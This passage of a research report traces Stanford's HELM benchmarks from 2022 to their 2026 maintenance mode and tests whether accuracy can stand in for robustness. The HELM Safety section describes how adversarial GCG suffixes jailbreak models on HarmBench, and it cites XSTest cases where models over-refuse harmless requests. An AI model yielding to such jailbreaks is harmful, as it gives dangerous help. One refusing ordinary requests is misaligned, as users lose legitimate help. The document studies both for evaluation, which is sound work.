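The choice of the five examples usually made little difference. For 24 of 28 models, the typical gap between the best and worst of three sets of examples was less than 3 points. On NaturalQuestions with a source text, though, the typical gap was 17 points. OpenAI's davinci scored 37.6%, 61.1% and 63.6% there with the three sets.

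Wording mattered more for some models than for others. With one version of the instructions and labels, Anthropic's model scored 67.3% on the same scenario, while BLOOM dropped from about 60% to 8.5%. Liang and colleagues suspected that part of the problem was how each model splits text into tokens, the units it processes.

The biggest differences arose with multiple-choice questions. An evaluator can show the model all the options at once and ask for a letter, as in a school exam, or present each option separately and see which one the model considers most probable. The separate scores can also be adjusted for how probable each option is without the question. On HellaSwag, OPT scored 79.1% with separate options, 54.8% with the adjustment and 30.2% with all options together, which is little better than guessing. On OpenBookQA, the best format depended on the model:

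| Format | OPT | Anthropic's model |
|---|---|---|
| Separate options | 44.6% | 44.4% |
| Separate options, adjusted | 58.6% | 55.8% |
| All options together | 30.9% | 69.6% |

The two models are almost equal in the first format, OPT is slightly ahead in the second, and Anthropic's model leads by 39 points in the third. The questions and correct answers are the same in all three formats, so a model that was robust in HELM's own sense of invariance should score about the same in each.

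Liang and colleagues had chosen simple, general prompts because they wanted developers to build models that respond to ordinary language without a special formula. They acknowledged that the OpenBookQA result raises the question of how to compare models fairly. Using the same prompt for every model puts some at a disadvantage, but giving each model its best prompt hides how much its performance depends on the wording.

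## From HELM Lite to maintenance mode, 2023 to 2026

HELM's 2022 benchmark was broad but slow and expensive to run. In December 2023, CRFM released a smaller benchmark, which Liang, Mai and colleagues introduced in *HELM Lite*. It tests only capabilities, on nine scenarios. They renamed the 2022 benchmark HELM Classic and kept the name HELM for the software on which they and others would build further benchmarks.

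### What HELM Lite removed

The team listed what it had left out and gave a reason in each case:

| Left out of HELM Lite | Reason given |
|---|---|
| Typos and changes of dialect, gender and names | robustness and fairness scores correlated well with accuracy |
| Calibration | many newer models do not reveal their probabilities |
| Perplexity (how well a model predicts a body of text) | the same, and long documents are awkward to process |
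| Two of the three sets of prompt examples | simplicity; the team hoped that overall results would stay stable |
| Information retrieval (MS MARCO) | very expensive to run |
| Safety | a separate benchmark, planned with the industry consortium MLCommons, would cover it |

The team dropped the perturbations because its measures of robustness had correlated with accuracy in 2022. It limited this claim to "the simple ones we defined in HELM Classic", which leaves open whether better measures would also have correlated with accuracy.

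HELM Lite dropped some tests that are not in the list of cuts. HELM Classic had contrast sets only for BoolQ and IMDB, and HELM Lite includes neither dataset, so the contrast sets are gone. Some models had scored far lower on the contrast sets than on accuracy, so the correlation with accuracy is a poor reason for dropping them. HELM Lite also lacks CivilComments, which has labels for eight identities. The comparison of African-American and white English on Twitter was dropped because it relied on perplexity. The team explained why it removed the metrics but did not mention that HELM was losing its best data on real groups.

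HELM Lite stopped measuring calibration for all its models, but its reason is sound only for those that developers offer solely through an interface that hides probabilities. Of the 31 models on its list, 10 were open, including Llama 2 and Mistral, and anyone who runs an open model can read its probabilities. For the others, an evaluator could have asked the model to state its confidence, or repeated a question to see how often the answer changed, though these methods cost more and don't measure the same thing as the one in HELM Classic.

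Using a single set of prompt examples was riskier for some scenarios than others. One of the riskier ones that HELM Lite kept was NaturalQuestions with a source text, because the choice of examples had made a large difference on it in 2022.

HELM Lite made one kind of sensitivity part of its accuracy score by marking a correct answer wrong if the model puts it in the wrong format. Liang and colleagues defended this by arguing that a program reading the answer needs a fixed format. GPT-4 Turbo ranked below the older GPT-4 because it followed the instructions less well. Readers of the leaderboard cannot tell formatting errors from a lack of knowledge.

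### Images and speech

Although the main text benchmark lost its robustness score, benchmarks for other kinds of model kept one. A month before HELM Lite, *Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (Lee, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2023) introduced HEIM, which tests models that generate images from text descriptions. Lee and Yasunaga had both worked on WILDS and HELM. HEIM rates 26 models on 12 aspects, including robustness. To measure robustness, the team added typos to image captions and checked how much the models' scores changed, for example on an automatic rating of how well the image matches the caption. To measure fairness, they rewrote captions in African American dialect or swapped the genders in them.

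This measure is more lenient than HELM Classic's, which took the worse result for each question. If typos make half of the pictures worse and the other half better by the same amount, the average change is zero, but HELM Classic's method would have counted every picture that got worse.

The next benchmark in this line, *VHELM* (2024), covers models that answer questions about images. It defines robustness as giving the desired answer despite changes to the text that preserve its meaning, and tests this with HELM Classic's typos. The typos had only a slight effect on the 22 models. CRFM's text benchmark had dropped these perturbations ten months earlier as uninformative, and the VHELM results somewhat support that decision.

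VHELM also goes further than its definition. Under robustness, it includes Unicorn, a set of questions about sketches and unusual photographs, and its researchers concluded that the models "are not robust to distribution shifts". This is the closest any of these releases came to the subject of WILDS. Some results on Unicorn and the overall ranking were:

| Model | Overall rank | Accuracy on Unicorn |
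|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 1 | 81.5% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 2 | 82.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 62.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (001) | 11 | 88.6% |
| IDEFICS 2 (8B) | 17 | 62.9% |

The model ranked eleventh overall did best on unusual images, and the model ranked fourth scored slightly below a small open model ranked seventeenth, so the overall ranking was a poor guide to performance on these images. But the test does not isolate the effect of a distribution shift. It has no matching set of ordinary images with the same questions, and the researchers suggested that the unusual images might be harder. Koh and colleagues had warned of this problem for photographs of wheat. The VHELM team also did not know which of these models had seen many sketches in training.

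VHELM also compares accuracy between real groups, for instance on faces of different races, genders and ages and on images from different regions. It found no significant differences across regions or between standard English and the simulated dialect. The researchers thought this might mean the tests were weak, and warned that existing benchmarks may not truly measure fairness.

*AHELM* (2025) extended the framework to models that process speech and other sounds. WILDS had left out speech recognition for lack of suitable public data. AHELM tests robustness by adding artificial or environmental noise to recordings at three levels. The score is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate, 3.9%. For comparison, the team built three simpler systems that each pass the output of a dedicated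 speech recognizer to a language model. These came second, third and fifth out of 17.

AHELM introduced a third meaning of robustness. It reports the error rate in noise without subtracting the error rate in quiet, so a model that transcribes everything badly also gets a bad robustness score. HEIM reports how much the score changes when the input is perturbed, and HELM Classic reports the worse of the original and perturbed scores.

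For fairness, AHELM compares error rates for male and female speakers. Most models showed no statistically significant difference. The significant differences favoured women on one dataset and men on the other. With 17 systems and more than one test for most of them, chance alone would produce a few significant results. AHELM's definition of fairness also includes ethnicity and age, but its tests compare only the sexes. AHELM does not treat speakers with rare accents, whom Hashimoto and colleagues had worried about in 2018, as a separate group.

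### What safety came to mean

The safety benchmark promised with HELM Lite appeared in 2024. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark* (2024), from the MLCommons working group, covers only chats in English between an adult and a general-purpose assistant. It defines 13 hazard categories, seven of which have tests, and three types of user: typical, malicious and vulnerable. According to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024), the group, which included Stanford researchers, released version 1.0 that December.

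CRFM had by then published a safety benchmark of its own. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *HELM Safety*, ran 24 models through five existing tests, because developers reported results on so few of the same ones that nobody could compare their models:

| Test | Contents | A good result |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 58,492 multiple-choice questions that invite stereotypes | the correct, unbiased answer |
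| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 plainly harmful requests | the model does not help |
| HarmBench | 321 harmful requests | the model does not help |
| AnthropicRedTeam | 38,961 attempts by testers to provoke harmful answers | the model does not help |
| XSTest | 450 prompts, some harmful and some that only look harmful | the model helps with the harmless ones only |

The language models GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B grade the answers on every test except BBQ. Kaiyom and colleagues tried other judges, but some refused to read harmful text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned a usable grade for only 73% of one difficult set of answers.

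Four of the five tests thus measure safety by whether a model refuses requests that it should refuse. Amodei and colleagues had used the word in 2016 for preventing accidents, such as confident errors on unfamiliar data. A medical model that misreads scans from a new hospital would lose no points on HELM Safety. The change makes sense for chatbots, which anybody can ask for instructions to build a weapon. But HELM Lite had dropped robustness as a capability metric and HELM Safety did not take it up, so neither half of HELM tested for the older problem.

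XSTest nevertheless continues part of the earlier research under another name. One of its harmless questions asks how to "kill" a Docker process, which means stopping a program. A model that refuses has learned a spurious correlation between the word "kill" and harmful requests. XSTest reveals this as Waterbirds does, by including cases where the correlation fails. Like the contrast sets, it also requires a model to change its behaviour when the meaning changes.

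The interest in worst cases survived in the study of jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to do what its developer has trained it to refuse. Kaiyom and colleagues took nine of the models and repeated HarmBench with a string of apparent nonsense added to each request. An automatic method called GCG had produced these strings. The scores, where 1 means no harmful answers, were:

| Model | Plain requests | With added string |
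|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.981 | 0.879 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.913 | 0.625 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.898 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.849 | 0.765 |
| GPT-4o | 0.829 | 0.622 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 0.727 | 0.630 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 0.640 | 0.483 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.633 | 0.281 |
| Mixtral (8x7B) | 0.451 | 0.314 |

Scores fell by an average of 26%, or 19 points on a 100-point scale. The ranking also changed, with Claude 3 Haiku dropping from second place to fourth and the smaller Llama 3 rising from sixth to third. A buyer who compared the models only on plain requests would have misjudged how well they resist this attack.

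HELM Classic left out adversarial examples because they required many queries. Reusing ready-made strings avoids those queries, but an attacker who adapts to a particular model can do at least as well as one who doesn't. The right-hand column therefore shows how well each model withstands one fixed attack, and the model's worst-case robustness may be much lower.

The comparison did not become a regular part of the leaderboard. Stanford NLP's result files for an early release from autumn 2024 include a separate group for the requests with added strings, but by May 2025 its directory for version 1.7.0 listed only the five basic tests. AnthropicRedTeam contains attacks that people devised, but HELM Safety uses them as a fixed set of questions, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *Anthropic Red Team* describes, so no attacker responds to the model's answers.

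HELM Safety's main score is the mean of the five tests, which brings back the problem that worst-group accuracy was meant to solve. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists the scores as they stood in November 2025:

| Model | Mean of five tests | HarmBench | Lowest of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
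| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.96 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.95 |
| Grok-4 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.92 |

Grok-4 has a respectable mean score of 0.84 on HELM Safety, but it scored only 0.40 on the hardest of the five tests. The other four barely separate the models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SimpleSafetyTests* marks the test of the same name as saturated, meaning that it no longer distinguishes well between models. If HELM Safety had ranked models by their worst test score, the gap between first and last place would have been 0.57 instead of 0.14.

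Kaiyom and colleagues cautioned that HELM Safety cannot certify a model as safe and that even the highest-scoring models would very probably still behave unsafely at times.

### Capabilities, medicine and languages

The text benchmarks that followed mostly measured what models can do. HELM Capabilities, released in March 2025, has one scenario each for general knowledge, reasoning, following instructions, dialogue and mathematics. Its scores are accuracies or grades from other language models. It doesn't test models on altered questions, compare groups or measure calibration. Stanford CRFM's announcement listed repairs to the scoring software under the heading "Pipeline Robustness". For example, the official program for one test failed to recognize some correct answers because models stated them in so many formats. HELM Lite had penalized models for such differences, but Stanford CRFM changed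 the program for HELM Capabilities to accept them.

CRFM also changed how it combined the scores. HELM Classic and HELM Lite had ranked models by mean win rate, the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins, averaged over the scenarios. Losing a comparison by a tenth of a point counts the same under this rule as losing by 40 points. HELM Capabilities uses the mean score, which at least reflects the size of a failure. CRFM's stated reasons were that the win rate depends on which other models are compared and that tiny differences can reverse a ranking.

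Results still depended on prompts and scoring methods, as HELM Classic had found in 2022. CRFM compared its results on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, with those from other sources. Llama 3.1 70B scored 63.9% on HELM, 62.8% on the test's own leaderboard and 47.9% on a third leaderboard. Qwen2.5 72B's scores ranged from 51.4% to 71.6%. The announcement describes these gaps as a problem of comparing leaderboards, and HELM Capabilities has no score for how much a model's performance depends on how a question is presented.

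In June 2025 CRFM added a way to estimate a model's average score from fewer questions. It relies on the Rasch model, a formula from educational testing. If θ is the ability of a language model and b the difficulty of a question, the probability of a right answer is

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance of correctly answering one of difficulty 2. The software first estimates the difficulty of every question from many models' answers. It then gives a new model the questions it has about an even chance of answering correctly, because these reveal the most about its ability.

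On CivilComments, CRFM found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's estimated ability and its average score. The formula gives each model a single ability and each question a single difficulty, so it cannot show that comments about Muslims are unusually hard for one model but not for another. The method predicts averages well but would be a poor tool for finding the group on which a model performs worst, which was WILDS's purpose in including the dataset.

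In *MedHELM*, Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) turned to medicine. Most of them work at Stanford's medical school, and Liang is a coauthor. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025) describes the benchmark's 35 datasets and 121 clinical tasks, which fall into five categories: clinical decisions, communication with patients, writing notes, research and administration. These categories separate kinds of work rather than hospitals or groups of patients, the divisions that mattered in WILDS, although some datasets belong to particular institutions and remain private.

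HELM Long Context, from September 2025, tests whether models can use very long texts. Two of its tasks place the passage containing the answer among hundreds of irrelevant ones. This resembles a robustness test, since the irrelevant text should not affect the answer. But CRFM reports only the score on the long version, so a reader cannot see how much of the error comes from the irrelevant text. Two other tasks use novels with the main characters' names replaced, to make it harder for a model to answer from memory.

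*HELM Arabic* (Mai, Taleb and Elhagry, December 2025) combined seven existing tests. One of them, AraTrust, covers safety and includes direct attacks, indirect attacks and harmless requests that contain sensitive words. CRFM produced the leaderboard with the company Arabic.AI, and a model from that company had the highest mean score.

One text benchmark, *The Mighty ToRR* (2025), kept robustness in its name. It uses the HELM software to test reasoning about tables on ten datasets, presenting the tables in several formats and with perturbations. This covers a gap left by HELM Classic, which altered the questions but kept the prompt format fixed. ToRR applies only to tables, and CRFM did not add anything similar to its general text leaderboards.

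### Releases and concerns

The table shows what each general release measures as a separate aspect or score. A dash means the release has no such measure.

| Release | Perturbations | Differences between groups | Calibration | Jailbreaks | Distribution shift | Robustness a named aspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Classic (2022) | typos, contrast sets | yes, where data allowed | yes | – | – | yes |
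| HEIM (2023) | typos | simulated, by altering captions | – | – | – | yes |
| HELM Lite (2023) | – | – | – | – | – | no |
| VHELM (2024) | typos | race, gender, age, region | – | harmful text inside images | partly, with unusual images | yes |
| HELM Safety (2024) | – | – (tests for stereotypes) | – | recorded attacks; GCG on nine models | – | no |
| HELM Capabilities (2025) | – | – | – | – | – | no |
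| MedHELM (2025) | – | – | – | – | – | no |
| AHELM (2025) | noise | male and female speakers | – | spoken attacks | – | yes |
| HELM Long Context (2025) | – | – | – | – | – | no |
| HELM Arabic (2025) | – | – | – | attacks in one of seven tests | – | no |

Robustness remained a named aspect for images and sound but disappeared from CRFM's general benchmarks for text. The most likely explanation is that HEIM, VHELM and AHELM each adapted the 2022 list of aspects to a new kind of model, while the text benchmarks started again from a selection of recent datasets. Nobody at CRFM seems to have argued that robustness matters more for images than for text.

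CRFM did not bring calibration back in any later release, even though several included open models. Calibration is the only concern in the table that CRFM dropped for a technical reason.

### What developers reveal about training data

The HELM team said in 2022 that it had left out distribution shift partly because it lacked information about what models were trained on. CRFM's Foundation Model Transparency Index tracks this kind of information, scoring developers out of 100 for what they disclose. In the 2025 edition the average score was 40, down from 58 the year before, and training data was among the subjects on which developers disclosed least. The two averages are not strictly comparable, because the researchers changed some of the criteria and added companies, but they give no reason to think that the lack of information about training data has eased since 2022.

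The HELM paper *AHELM* evaluates 14 audio models but gives a training-data cutoff date for only the three from OpenAI. It puts a question mark beside the eleven from Google and Alibaba. An evaluator who does not know even the year of the latest training data cannot tell which recordings would be new to the model.

This strengthens the case against testing for new domains, but not against comparing groups of people, which VHELM and AHELM did without such information.

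### Maintenance mode

As late as August 2025, AHELM's researchers planned to add new tests and models over time. On 1 June 2026, HELM entered maintenance mode.

Under the policy, Stanford CRFM adds no new features to the software and no new results to the leaderboards, and its maintainers no longer actively participate in other people's research projects. Volunteers still fix significant bugs when they have time. They also accept code for well-known models and tests, so other researchers can keep using HELM to evaluate new models. Anyone may develop a separate version under the software's open licence. The policy lists alternative programs for users who need active support.

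CRFM does not explain the decision in the policy. It mentions a lack of "bandwidth" only to explain why the maintainers cannot support research collaborations, which suggests a shortage of people or money. It also does not say whether the benchmarks had achieved their purpose.

Some work has continued. On 3 June 2026, two days after the change, Mai and colleagues published a correction to HELM Arabic. A bug had removed the source text from some questions. Fixing it changed some scores slightly.

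Anyone can also run the older robustness tests, which use typos and contrast sets, on a current model. Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, the guide to the software, still presents HELM as a way to reproduce the 2022 paper's results, but repeating the original comparison will become harder as companies withdraw the models it tested. The guide's examples of metrics beyond accuracy are now efficiency, bias and toxicity, and do not include robustness.

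## Does accuracy stand in for robustness?

HELM Lite dropped the tests that used typos and dialect changes because HELM's robustness and fairness scores had correlated well with accuracy in 2022. If the most accurate models are also the most robust, a second measurement is unnecessary. This argument holds only if the correlation gives users the information they need, if it reflects how the models behave rather than how the score is calculated, and if typos resemble the changes in input that occur in real use.

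### What a correlation leaves out

Suppose three invented models answer the same questions before and after some change to the input:

| Model | Original | After the change | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| Q | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| R | 70% | 50% | 20 points |

The correlation between the two scores is 1. It would also be 1 if no model lost any accuracy, because a correlation measures only how closely the points follow a straight line. A hospital that requires 75% accuracy would accept P and Q on their original scores, although neither meets the requirement after the change. Liang and colleagues also tried Spearman correlations and found much the same pattern in HELM, but these compare only rankings, so they don't depend on the size of the drop either.

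The correlation is enough for a buyer who has already decided to take one of the three models, because P is best in both columns. Someone who has to decide whether any of them is good enough to use, or how many cases a human should check, needs to know more.

Nearly uniform drops in accuracy also seem to occur in practice. *OODBench* (2026) compared nine models that process images and text, using out-of-distribution (OOD) images and images that were merely hard. The variance of the drop across models was 4.6 times as large for the hard images as for the OOD ones. Similar drops change the models' ranking less, so a leaderboard would reveal little of them. Models that dropped more on hard images tended to drop less on OOD images (correlation −0.65), but with only nine models this could be chance.

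### A correlation built into the score

Because HELM's robustness score also counts the unchanged question, it cannot exceed accuracy, as Liang and colleagues note in Appendix C.3 of the 2022 paper. Where answers are simply right or wrong, the score is

Robustness = accuracy × s

where s is the share of a model's right answers that stay right after the change. The stability of the model is in s, but the score also contains accuracy itself.

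Suppose that s is independent of accuracy, and that a set of models has accuracies spread evenly between 30% and 80% and values of s spread evenly between 50% and 100%. Some models then lose half of their right answers and others lose none, and accuracy does not predict which. The correlation between accuracy and robustness is still 0.80, and it rises to 0.93 if s varies only between 70% and 100%.

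A fairer test would compare accuracy with s, the share of its score that a model keeps after the typos. In 2022, TNLG v2 kept 54% of its NarrativeQA score, while GPT-NeoX kept 96% of its score on film reviews. HELM's team published every prompt and answer, so anyone can calculate s for all 30 models, but the correlations in the paper use the combined score instead.

Calibration has no such built-in link to accuracy. The two had a correlation above 0.8 on OpenBookQA, but on HellaSwag more accurate models tended to be worse calibrated, with a correlation above 0.85 between accuracy and calibration error. Accuracy therefore can't stand in for calibration, and HELM Lite dropped calibration for a different reason.

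### Accuracy on the line

The HELM team had outside evidence for expecting a correlation between accuracy and robustness. Miller, Taori and colleagues had found one under real distribution shifts in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large image networks, and tested each on new data from the training distribution and on data from a shifted one. Five of the paper's nine authors were at Stanford, including Liang, Sagawa and Koh.

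When they plotted one accuracy against the other, the points followed a line most closely after a probit transformation. The probit of an accuracy, Φ⁻¹(a), is the point on a standard normal distribution below which a share a of the values lie. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% about 2. The line is then

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = slope × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + offset

With an invented slope of 1 and an offset of −0.5, the accuracies are:

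| ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 51% | 19 points |
| 80% | 63% | 17 points |
| 90% | 78% | 12 points |
| 95% | 87% | 8 points |

All four models lie exactly on the line, yet even the best one makes two and a half times as many errors after the shift. A developer who knows the line's slope and offset can use in-distribution accuracy to predict the drop, but finding them requires testing a range of models under the shift.

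The fit was often remarkably close. R² is the share of the variation in (transformed) OOD accuracy that the line accounts for:

| Shift | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.2, a close imitation | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| ImageNet to ImageNetV2, a close imitation | 0.996 | 219 |
| FMoW, satellite images from later years | 0.984 | 162 |
| YCB-Objects, new lighting and textures | 0.975 | 39 |
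| iWildCam, new camera traps, pretrained models | 0.881 | 66 |
| iWildCam, new camera traps, models trained from scratch | 0.536 | 63 |

The FMoW result is good evidence for using accuracy as a substitute for robustness, because its score is accuracy in the region of the world where the model does worst. Training longer or on more data of the same kind moved models along the line but not off it, at least on the datasets the researchers checked.

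Camelyon17, the tumour dataset that tests models on a new hospital, was a clear exception. Models with 95% accuracy on data from the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new one. Large differences remained after the researchers averaged ten training runs of each model. Strong data augmentation reduced these differences, but pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the correlation between the two accuracies. Random noise on CIFAR-10 photographs also weakened the correlation, giving an R² of 0.44, but R² rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the photographs.

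Miller and colleagues proposed a simple model of how a line can arise. Two classes of data are centred on μ and −μ in a space with d dimensions, with a spread of σ. A linear classifier has a direction θ of length 1, and its accuracy is Φ(θ·μ / σ). The shift multiplies the centres by α and the spread by γ, and also moves the centres by a distance β in a random direction Δ. Accuracy becomes

Φ((α θ·μ + β θ·Δ) / (γσ))

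In a high-dimensional space, a random direction Δ is almost perpendicular to any fixed direction θ, so θ·Δ is close to zero. The probit of the new accuracy is then about α/γ times the probit of the old accuracy for any classifier. Deviations from this linear relationship shrink in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions.

This requires the shift to be unrelated to what the classifier has learned. The researchers pointed out that the linear relationship can fail if an adversary who knows the models chooses Δ. A spurious correlation can have a similar effect. If a classifier relies on the water behind a bird and the new photographs change the water, Δ is no longer at right angles to θ.

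The finding also supports HELM less than it may seem to. Miller and colleagues limited their main conjecture to models trained by ERM on the same training distribution. HELM's 30 language models had different and mostly undisclosed training data, so they shared no common ID distribution. In the 2021 experiments, models trained on other data sometimes followed a different line. Miller and colleagues also said that researchers should not work only on ID accuracy.

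Where the line does hold, *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) predicts OOD performance from how often pairs of models give the same answer, which a developer can measure without labels from the new domain.

### Effective robustness

If better models also do better under a shift, a method can raise OOD accuracy without doing anything specific about the shift. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore measured robustness against a baseline. Let β(x) be the OOD accuracy that the line predicts for a standard model with ID accuracy x. The effective robustness of a model f is

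ρ(f) = OOD accuracy of f − β(ID accuracy of f)

In their example, one model falls from 80% to 75% and another from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate after the shift, but it lost 14 points, compared with 5 for the first. On the invented line above, standard models with these ID accuracies would score 63% and 78% after the shift, so the first model's effective robustness is about 12 points and the second's is about −2.

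Effective robustness can mislead on its own, because a method may raise it while making a model worse on both kinds of data. Taori and colleagues also calculated relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy that a method causes. Networks trained to resist adversarial examples had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on video frames. But the ResNet-50 networks among them had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points, because they had lost so much ordinary accuracy.

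The study tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Most methods designed for robustness gave no effective robustness on natural shifts, and success on synthetic changes such as noise and blur predicted effective robustness on natural shifts only weakly, if at all. Only training on larger and more varied data helped under several natural shifts, and it sometimes failed. For example, one network trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points.

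This is the most direct evidence against treating robustness to typos as representative of robustness in general, though it concerns images. Liang and colleagues deliberately kept HELM's perturbations natural and mild. A misspelled question still has the same subject, and usually the same writer and period, so a model can handle it well and still fail on questions from another profession or decade.

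On iWildCam, macro F1 rose from 47.0 with standard training in 2020 to 59.9 with FLYP in 2022 at the training camera traps, and from 31.0 to 46.0 at new ones. If the line has a slope of 1 on the probit scale, a standard model that scored 59.9 at the training traps would score about 43 at new ones. On that rough assumption, about 12 of the 15 points gained at new traps come from general improvement and only about 3 are effective robustness, though a different slope would change the split.

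### When the line slopes the other way

A shift can also reverse the relation between ID and OOD accuracy. If the new bird photographs swap the usual backgrounds, relying on the background lowers OOD accuracy even though it raised ID accuracy, so the model that was better before the shift can be worse after it. Several large studies had never found this pattern in real data.

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found an inverse correlation in Camelyon17. They took ten networks that the WILDS team had trained and retrained only the last layer of each, using ten random seeds and one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers. For nearly every network, the classifiers with higher ID accuracy had lower accuracy at the new hospital. The differences in ID accuracy were small, so the researchers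 also trained sets of 24 classifiers with a penalty for relying on the same features. These classifiers showed the trade-off clearly, though over part of the range both accuracies rose together.

The pattern disappeared when Teney and colleagues plotted only classifiers trained for ten passes and put all ten networks in one chart, because differences between the networks hid the trend within each one. Teney and colleagues concluded that earlier studies had missed the pattern by sampling too narrow a range of models. They found inverse patterns, to varying degrees, on four of five further datasets, including Waterbirds. In such cases, a developer who chooses a model by ID accuracy will miss the models that do best after the shift.

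*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data combined with many irrelevant features can also be enough to make the correlation negative.

A positive correlation over a whole test set can also conceal a negative one within it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, recorded which OOD examples each of hundreds or thousands of models got right. They then searched for the subset of a given size on which accuracy had the lowest correlation with ID accuracy. The largest subsets with a correlation of about −0.3 or below were:

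| Dataset | OOD examples | Subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, fifth hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Camelyon17, fourth hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita, wildlife at another camera trap | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS, sketches instead of photographs and paintings | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

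On the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 for all images but −0.60 for images from patients with conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. Models that were better overall tended to do worse on these patients. According to MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, some of the best models at the first hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at the second.

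A model can be worse than another on three quarters of the images and still have the higher average accuracy. Suppose model B is better than model A on ID data. A scores 80% on the large subset and 40% on the rest, and B scores 78% and 80%. The averages are 70% for A and 78.5% for B, because B is only two points worse on the large subset and 40 points better on the rest. The sign of a correlation doesn't show the size of a loss, so the shares in the table don't measure how much harm choosing the wrong model would do.

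Salaudeen and colleagues used separate models for the search and the final test, so the subsets do not merely reflect the quirks of the models used to find them. This matters because a search through thousands of examples could find some that fit by chance. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and the examples that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone does not explain the result. But the method can identify such examples only after many models have answered them, and the study used models such as BERT, GPT-2 and vision transformers, which are far behind those of 2026.

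In an earlier paper with researchers at Stanford, *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) set out conditions under which a shift can show whether a model relies on spurious correlations. If a test meets them, ID and OOD accuracy should not have a strong positive correlation. Most popular benchmarks do show one, which suggests that their shifts leave harmful spurious correlations intact. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen criticized the assumption that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in use.

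The same reasoning applies to HELM. Typos leave most shortcuts in a text as useful as before, so one would expect scores on text with typos to correlate highly with accuracy even for models that rely on shortcuts. Some models' scores collapsed on HELM's contrast sets, which did break some shortcuts.

### Evidence from recent models

Systems built on more recent language models can still fail on new domains. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) examined classifiers that detect malicious prompts. One applied logistic regression, a simple linear method, to the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers first tested it in the usual way, on held-out prompts from the training datasets. They then left one whole dataset out of training at a time and tested the classifier on that dataset.

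AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one. The classifier's AUC was 0.997 on the usual test, which used familiar sources, and 0.912 on datasets left out of training. It therefore misranked 3 in 1,000 pairs on familiar sources and 88 in 1,000 on new ones. The two usual tests, held-out prompts and cross-validation, both overestimated every model's performance on new data. The average gap understates the problem because it includes harmless datasets on which the classifier was nearly perfect whether or not it had trained on them.

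The researchers controlled the data for the task and tested a shift away from it, so they did not need a full record of what Llama had seen in pretraining. If Llama had already seen some of the left-out prompts, that would probably have made the gap smaller.

Changes in wording also still matter. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reworded the questions in existing benchmarks and drew 1,000 samples of the new versions for each comparison. It concluded that language models have limited robustness to surface changes in language. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) cites earlier findings that changing the prompt format can alter the ranking of models. In those cases, accuracy in one format does not even put models in the right order, though it should if the correlation argument holds.

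Some gaps have narrowed in the best models. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) studied language models as judges that choose the better of two answers. A robust judge should make the same choice when the answers swap places. Most judges changed their choices more often on a harder benchmark than on an easier one, three of them at least 2.4 times as often. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed theirs only 0.6 times as often on the harder benchmark. They were also the only judges to stay in the top three on all three benchmarks. This supports the view that robustness comes with general ability, at least among the best models, though relative rates don't show how often the two models still changed their choices. VHELM's finding that typos had only a slight effect on 22 models also supports this view.

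The evidence on dialects is older and mixed. HELM found a gap for every model in 2022 and VHELM found no significant one in 2024, but the two studies used different tasks as well as different models, so they can't show whether the gap has closed.

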